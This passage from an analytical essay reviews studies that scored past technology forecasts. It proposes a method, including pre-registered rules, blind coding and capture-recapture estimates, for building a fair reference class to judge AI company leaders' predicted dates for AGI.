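Most studies that scored whole sets of technology predictions found a more mixed record than the near-total failure that lists chosen by outcome can suggest. However, the studies used very different tests.

| Study | Predictions scored | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | 45% |
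| Kott and Perconti | 81 | About 20 to 30 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 10; 11 or more | Arrival within 30% of the horizon | 38–39%; 14% |
| Arb Research | 458 | 30 or more | Unambiguously right, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44% |
| Luu | Three futurists' predictions | Varied | True as written | 3–10% |

Of Kahn and Wiener's predictions, 55% missed. If a compiler started with a set of predictions that accurate and produced a list that was 90% wrong, the compiler must have been about seven times as likely to include a given miss as a given hit. That ratio is plausible for someone looking for embarrassing quotations, so such a list is compatible with a record in which nearly half the predictions came true.

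Luu's results suggest that picking out failed predictions doesn't explain every bad record. Fame may have favored futurists who made bold claims, but Luu didn't choose them for being wrong. When Luu counted all their predictions, at least 90% of the scored ones were wrong.

A high score also has limitations. Kott and Perconti point out that they didn't count technologies that appeared but that nobody had predicted. That omission matters a great deal to an army that wants to avoid surprises, but less to someone deciding whether to believe a particular executive's date.

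### Builders and observers

Hardly any of these forecasters were founders or executives predicting their own products. Kahn and Wiener worked at a think tank, Arb scored predictions by writers, and most of Mullins's documents came from governments, research institutes and international organisations. No study appears to have scored a complete set of dated predictions by company heads and compared it with outsiders' predictions about the same technologies.

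The closest study is Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared 1,556 predictions by Americans with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. This is some evidence against giving insiders' predictions extra weight because of their knowledge. But experts who don't work for a company building the technology lack both a founder's private information and a founder's reasons to sound optimistic, so the study can't show whether the information improves accuracy more than the optimism reduces it.

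Mullins's collection includes some insiders' forecasts, since two of the documents are NASA's predictions about space. Mullins grouped these with the United Nations' projections of city populations as government reports, so the published findings don't show how accurate NASA's predictions were. Someone could use the underlying spreadsheets to assess them separately, but the result would describe a public agency rather than a company seeking investors.

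The evidence most favourable to insiders comes from Luu, who found that people working in the industry did much better than the futurists. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who worked at Amazon and Google, made nine scorable predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Under the same strict rules used for the futurists, Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 (50%). Giving credit for the right general direction raised the score to between 7 and 8. Luu was also impressed by internal memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system.

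However, Luu chose these insiders from memory because they had good records, and acknowledges that this could introduce survivorship bias. Luu replies that Yegge continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him, which makes luck a less likely explanation. That argument is harder to make for Microsoft, which outlasted many of its rivals. A fair comparison would also need the memos that executives at Novell and other declining competitors wrote at the time. The Microsoft memos gave no clear dates, so they can't be used to show whether insiders are good at predicting when something will happen.

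Luu thinks insiders did better because they had detailed knowledge and a steady supply of information. For example, Luu says the importance of mobile phones was obvious from inside Google years before many start-ups acted on it. But access to information wasn't enough for Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who had similar advantages to the memo writers and still said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain significant market share. He was talking about a competitor's product, so his incentives were the opposite of a founder's when announcing a launch date.

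### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, that it is difficult to learn much from the studies. Those by Albright, by Kott and Perconti, and by Fye and colleagues had many of the same weaknesses.

The most basic problem in checking forecasts is vague wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check against the actual level of about 370. But a 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew from the late 1960s onward, so the forecast could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" meant thousands, millions or billions of people. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the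 right records. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources that researchers found counted only people aged 15 and over.

Past forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so a scorer has to guess how confident they were, as with executives' hedged statements. Muehlhauser could judge Kahn and Wiener's confidence only because they happened to discuss betting odds, and he still had to work out what they meant.

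Long-range forecasters may not have been trying very hard to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or paid for even the best-known forecasting exercises had apparently never checked the forecasts. The forecasters also rarely competed on the same questions, so it is difficult to tell whether one group did better because of its methods or because its questions were easier.

Without a baseline, it is hard to know how difficult the questions were. In Tetlock's tournaments, the possible answers were fixed in advance, so a random guesser had a one-in-three chance on a question with three answers. A forecast such as "human hibernation by 2000" has no such obvious baseline. Mullins and Fye and colleagues each compared forecasts with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser found neither model convincing.

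He suggests comparing forecasts with a simple extrapolation of past trends, or with a poll of educated people taken at the same time. Nobody polled ordinary readers in 1967, but if they would have been right about 75% of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts by assuming only that computers would keep getting cheaper, Kahn and Wiener's 80% would be a small achievement. It would be a large one if the readers would have been right about only 30%.

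## How to build a fair reference class for AI executives' dates

A small team could use public documents to collect and score a complete set of company leaders' predicted dates. Because the team would already know how most of the technologies turned out, it would have to publish its rules before it began to search, to keep that knowledge from influencing the result.

### Choosing technologies and leaders

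The team should pick a past date, such as 1 January 2010, and choose technologies by a rule that uses only what people knew then. For example, the rule might include any technology that nobody yet sold and that at least five companies had together raised $500 million to build. Funding and the number of companies are good criteria because they show which technologies investors expected to work, including the ones that never did.

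Fuel made from plant waste would probably qualify in 2010, and so would machines that could sequence a human genome for $1,000. Few people would think to compare either one with AGI. Driverless cars would probably not qualify until a few years later, because Google's project was only about a year old in 2010. The team should therefore repeat the exercise for several starting dates, counting each technology only once. It should also report the results for lower and higher funding thresholds, in case the one it chose excludes a technology that would change the result.

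The next step is to list every company that was working on each technology at the starting date, along with its founders, chief executive and head of research. The list has to come from documents of the time, because a list based on today's fuel companies would omit Range Fuels, which closed its plant-waste fuel factory in Georgia in 2011, and KiOR, another company in the field, which filed for bankruptcy in 2014.

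Suppose ten companies each announced the same number of launch dates. Four survived and missed half their dates, while the other six failed and missed 90%. The miss rate for all ten is 74%, but a team that counted only the survivors would get 50%. Choosing the same job positions at every company keeps a company with talkative staff from dominating the record.

### Searching for what they said

The team then decides which texts to search, such as company filings, earnings call transcripts, and interviews in a fixed set of newspapers and trade magazines. If it chooses them in advance, nobody can add a prediction just because it is famous.

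Earnings calls are useful because analysts ask questions even when an executive has nothing to announce. On Nvidia's call in August 2026, someone asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the race to build AGI. According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Huang replied that there was little to argue about because the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is, but that AGI had already been achieved for many tasks. But private companies don't hold such calls, and start-ups that fail early leave few filings, so the search must also cover trade magazines and archived websites to find what their founders said.

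The team should record distant dates, reverse predictions and refusals as carefully as bold predictions. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, the only one rated simply "correct" was Marcus's reverse prediction that no single AI system would solve more than four of an agreed list of tasks by the end of the year. A log without reverse predictions would have contained no clear hits.

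Refusals can't be scored, but counting them shows whom the results describe. If reporters asked 40 leaders for a date and 15 declined, the miss rate applies only to the 25 who answered. That rate is suitable for judging an executive who has named a date, but it may not reflect how well leaders in general understand their technology.

The team also has to count statements rather than articles. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported this in Chinese, InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) in Ukrainian, and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* in English. A careless search would count this one prediction three times.

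Publication dates can mislead too. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman as saying he would be "very surprised" if there weren't extraordinarily capable models by 2030. The article is dated June 2026, but it is a new version of one from September 2025. In August 2026, Altman gave a much earlier date for a system he would call AGI: the end of 2026. A reader relying on publication dates would think his forecast had changed in two months, but the two statements were at least eleven months apart.

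### Deciding what each prediction means

People who know how a technology turned out may read old predictions more harshly or more kindly. The team should ask coders who don't know the outcome to define what would count as a hit. This is difficult when everyone knows that driverless cars were late, but the team can remove names and dates from the predictions. A coder might read that a company will offer "product X" to the public in at least one city within three years, and write down what "offer" and "public" require. Someone else then checks what happened. Language models could do much of this work cheaply, but their training data also includes the outcomes.

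At least two coders should read each statement, because sensible people can disagree about what it means. In 2025 Anthropic said that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A reader of jessicata's log complained that this sounds like a forecast of Nobel-level discoveries, which take years, and thought it covered only tasks that a prizewinner could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks. If coders disagree like this, the team can score both readings and publish both results.

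Coders should work from the speaker's own words wherever they can. The headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) is a much firmer claim than the one Brockman, OpenAI's president, made. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), a reporter asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

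Once the team has defined the events, it can score the predictions using the methods described earlier for open deadlines and repeated statements, so that 30 quotations about one technology don't count as 30 technologies.

A fair reference class should also include outsiders' forecasts of the same events from the same years, for example from surveys or stock analysts. Suppose that in 2010 a technology's builders expected it in 2015, outsiders expected it in 2030, and it arrived in 2020. Only the builders would be counted as having missed, because their date passed before the technology arrived. But they were off by five years and the outsiders by ten, so a reader in 2010 would have done better to believe the builders, which you couldn't tell from the builders' miss rate alone.

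### Estimating how many predictions the search missed

No search finds everything, but the overlap between two independent searches can show roughly how much is missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two people search the same texts separately. One finds 60 predictions, the other finds 50, and 30 appear in both sets. The second person found 30 of the first person's 60, or half. If that person found half of all the predictions, and half is 50, there must be about 100. In general, the estimated total is

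n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each person found and m is the number they both found. Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different predictions, so both of them missed about 20.

If 56 of the 80 predictions were misses, the observed miss rate would be 70%. If the 20 predictions the searchers overlooked were all hits, the true rate across all 100 would be 56%. If they were all misses, it would be 76%. These limits assume that 20 predictions were overlooked, but they don't depend on why. But 20 is an estimate, and chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 84 to 115. With 115 predictions, the limits widen to 49% and 79%.

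The team can also estimate the totals for hits and misses separately.

| | First search | Second search | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 48 | 32 | 24 | 64 |
| Hits | 12 | 18 | 6 | 36 |
| All | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

In this example, the searches found 56 of about 64 misses but only 24 of about 36 hits. Because misses were easier to find, the miss rate was 70% among the predictions found, while the best estimate of the true rate is 64%. But the estimate for hits depends on an overlap of only six predictions, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot.

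The method assumes that the second person is no more likely to find the predictions the first person found than to find any others. This assumption fails because famous people's predictions are easier to find. Both people will find what Elon Musk said on television, and both may overlook what the head of a bankrupt start-up told a trade magazine. Their results then overlap heavily, which makes the searches look more thorough than they were.

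Suppose there are 200 predictions, 40 famous and 160 obscure, and each person finds 90% of the famous ones and 15% of the obscure ones. Each finds 36 famous and 24 obscure predictions, 60 in all. On average, 32.4 famous and 3.6 obscure predictions appear on both lists, 36 in all, so the two lists together contain 84 different predictions. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, half the true number. The team would therefore believe it had missed 16 predictions when it had missed 116.

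Estimating the famous and obscure predictions separately solves the problem in this example, because 36 × 36 / 32.4 gives 40 famous predictions and 24 × 24 / 3.6 gives 160 obscure ones. In practice, fame is a matter of degree, so the team could group leaders by how often newspapers mentioned them in the year of the prediction. This would reduce the error but not eliminate it. The team should treat the estimated number of missing predictions as a minimum, and the limits on the miss rate as too narrow.

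Giving the two people different sources causes the opposite error. If one reads only filings and the other only interviews, they will find few of the same predictions even if both are thorough, and the estimate will be too high.

### Drawing up the list for AI

For AI, the rule might cover every company that by the end of 2023 had raised or spent at least $100 million to train its own general-purpose models. That would include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as smaller companies such as Mistral, Cohere and China's Zhipu.

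The list would also include Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and Google hired Character.AI's founders. A list of leading AI companies drawn up today would probably omit all three. A lower threshold and an earlier starting date would add Vicarious, a start-up that wanted to build human-level AI and that Alphabet bought in 2022.

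Leaders stay on the list when they change jobs. Ilya Sutskever would be listed as OpenAI's chief scientist, although he now runs Safe Superintelligence, and Yann LeCun would be listed as Meta's chief AI scientist, although he left in November 2025 to found AMI Labs (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). LeCun thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence, and said this view had made him unpopular at Meta. At Meta, a search limited to chief executives would have recorded Mark Zuckerberg's optimism but missed LeCun's doubts.

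OpenAI shows why the team has to record each person's statements separately. For *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, Heath (2026) interviewed the company's leaders at length that August. According to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026), Altman said around then that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the company 80% of the way there. Within days of Brockman's remarks in September, Altman reportedly called AGI announcements an irrelevant marketing term.

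The table gives recent statements by nine leaders. Quotation marks show the speaker's own English words, and everything else is a reporter's paraphrase or a translation.

| Leader | When | Statement | What would count | Due | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" | Undefined; AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" | Already here | Siegler |
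| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | August 2026 | AGI already achieved for many tasks | Undefined | Already here | 新智元 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year | Altman's own judgment | End of 2026 | 钛媒体 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | 2025 | "we basically have that by the end of next year" | AI that can act over unlimited periods | End of 2026 | jessicata |
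| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | August 2026 | Superhuman AI at the end of 2027 | Anything digital | End of 2027 | Marcus |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research within two years | Research in several fields | January 2028 | Kahn |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | "It's soon"; two to three years | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala; 澎湃新闻 |
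| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | 2025 | "Five to twenty" years | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | jessicata |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | January 2026 | "never" by training large language models | Human-level intelligence | No date | Kahn |

Anyone finishing this record would need to replace the paraphrases with transcripts and check for newer statements, especially from Suleyman and Sutskever, who may have changed their minds since 2025. They would also need to decide whether Huang belongs on the list, since Nvidia trains some models but mostly sells chips to the other companies.

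The nine leaders are predicting different things. Altman's and Suleyman's predictions fall due next, at the end of 2026. Outsiders can't check Altman's, because he decides what to call AGI and the system may stay inside the company. 钛媒体 suggests testing such a system on a broad, independently chosen sample of economically valuable tasks, which would fit OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Coders scoring the predictions should agree on such a test before the end of December.

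Hassabis has a stricter definition and a more concrete test. Kanchwala reports that he proposes an "Einstein Test", and in a 2025 remark in jessicata's log he described what seems to be the same idea, that an AI would have to come up with something like relativity from the information Einstein had. He said that was three to five years away, but elsewhere that year he said AGI would take five to ten, so a compiler could have recorded either figure without misquoting him.

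In January 2026, Hassabis still said AGI was five to ten years away. According to 澎湃新闻, he said in April that it was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, give or take one, and in October that it was two to three. In nine months, the latest year in his range moved from 2036 to 2029. Musk, by contrast, kept saying for a decade that driverless cars were about a year away. Hassabis may have been learning from real progress or catching up with his rivals' publicity, and only the outcome will help show which.

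### What a finished class would do to one date

Suppose the team finished its work and had 16 technologies whose builders had predicted arrival within five years. In four cases the actual wait was no more than 1.2 times the predicted one, in eight it was no more than twice as long, and in 12 no more than four times. The last four technologies took longer still or have not arrived. (These numbers are invented.)

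The middle of Hassabis's range is spring 2029, two and a half years from October 2026. Multiplying that wait by 1.2, 2 and 4 gives 3, 5 and 10 years. If AGI behaves like the technologies in the class, it has a 25% chance of arriving by October 2029, a 50% chance by October 2031 and a 75% chance by October 2036. This forecast is still based on his date, but it spans many years where his range spans one.

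Outsiders' forecasts allow a second calculation. Suppose the technologies in the class typically arrived 30% of the way from the insiders' date to the outsiders' date. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, about 21 years after the insiders' date of spring 2029. Thirty percent of 21 years is a little over six, which would put AGI around 2035. At 10%, it would be 2031.

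The second calculation is rougher, because the experts and Hassabis defined AGI differently. The experts also answered months before OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, and they might well give an earlier date now. A fair reference class would need outsiders who predicted the same event as the insiders and did so in the same year.

### Counting founders' optimism twice

The estimate of October 2031 already includes a correction for AI founders being a self-selected group of optimists. The founders in the reference class were self-selected too, and their optimism is one reason their technologies took longer than predicted. Doubling the wait again to correct for optimism would move the estimate to October 2036 without any new evidence.

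A further correction makes sense only if AI founders are more strongly selected than earlier founders were, and it should cover only the difference. In the cut-off model, founders who expected the technology within ten years were about 15 years too early on average. If the cut-off for AI founders were eight years instead, they would be about 17 years too early, so the extra correction would be about two years.

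The same reasoning applies to financial incentives. 钛媒体 argues that claims to be close to AGI help companies raise capital, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to go public. Founders of fuel and genome companies also had to impress investors. A reader who thinks AI companies exaggerate more than those companies did needs evidence, such as a larger gap between what their leaders say in public and in private.

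The objection doesn't apply to the records of Kahn and Wiener, who worked at a think tank, or Asimov, who wrote books. The accuracy of their forecasts includes no correction for founders' optimism, so anyone applying their record to Altman's date needs to add one. The objection also doesn't apply to correcting a list that leaves out hits, because that fixes the compiler's mistake and doesn't change how optimistic the founders were.

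### Too few technologies

A strict rule might admit only 12 technologies to the reference class. If eight of them were late, the rate would be 67%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 86%. With a range that wide, the rate may not be worth calculating.

A sample of 12 technologies, with four on time and eight late, would still rule out some popular claims. That result would be hard to explain if builders' dates were wrong 95% of the time, as a sceptic might say, or right 80% of the time, as an optimist might say. But it would not help much in choosing between error rates of 50% and 80%.

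A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace keeps a very small class from producing a rate of 0% or 100%. It adds two imaginary cases, one late and one not, before calculating the rate. If three out of three technologies were late, the estimated rate is 4/5, or 80%, instead of 100%. If eight out of 12 were late, it is 9/14, or 64%. The rule assumes that every rate was equally plausible to begin with, which is debatable.

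The team could lower the funding threshold to include more technologies. Sixty cases would give a much narrower interval, but many would be small projects that have little in common with AGI. The interval accounts only for chance in which technologies were late, not for how closely they resemble AGI. Keeping 12 good comparisons may therefore represent the uncertainty more accurately, even though the interval is wider.

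### Records kept from the start

Much of this work is necessary only because nobody kept a full list of predictions at the time. Some people now record theirs before they know the outcomes. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and human spaceflight. He promised to grade them every January until 2050.

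Brooks has built the technology himself and often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so his record is a good source of reverse predictions. But scoring these predictions too early can make his record look worse than it is. A prediction of "no earlier than 2035" fails as soon as the event happens, but it can't succeed until 2035. If Brooks had made 20 such predictions and four had failed by now, all the settled ones would be misses, even if the other 16 later came true. Forecasts that something will happen by a deadline have the opposite bias. Scoring only predictions whose dates have passed avoids both biases.

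The yearly log by jessicata covers many more people. It records predictions before their outcomes are known, so it can't favour spectacular failures as a list compiled afterwards can. However, jessicata calls it a "convenience sample" and prefers specific predictions about the near future, which are quicker to grade. Most of the graded predictions about 2025 overestimated AI's progress. jessicata attributes this partly to selection, because people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI soon.

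At least three of the 11 graded predictions came from people running AI companies: Musk, Amodei and Victor Taelin. Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his small start-up would have AGI by the end of 2025. All three predictions were wrong or mostly wrong in jessicata's judgment. Taelin's is a useful case because few people compiling predictions years later would think to look for him. One of jessicata's readers suggested writing a program to collect every checkable prediction made by about 100 influential people in AI over the previous two years. Starting from a list of people would make the result much less of a convenience sample, although the 100 most influential people still wouldn't include many founders like Taelin.

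The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel avoids the problem of who chooses to speak, since it asks all its members the same questions. Many of those questions have numerical answers that don't depend on a definition of AGI. For example, the panel expects AI to assist with 18% of working hours by 2030, up from 2%. But most of its members aren't executives, and the record can't show whether someone gives investors a different answer from the one they gave the survey.

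Shane Legg's 2009 forecast is useful today because he wrote down a full range of dates and left it online. None of these three records regularly collects anything similar from the heads of the AI companies. Every January, somebody could ask each of them for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI, using a fixed definition, and publish the answers along with the names of those who didn't reply.
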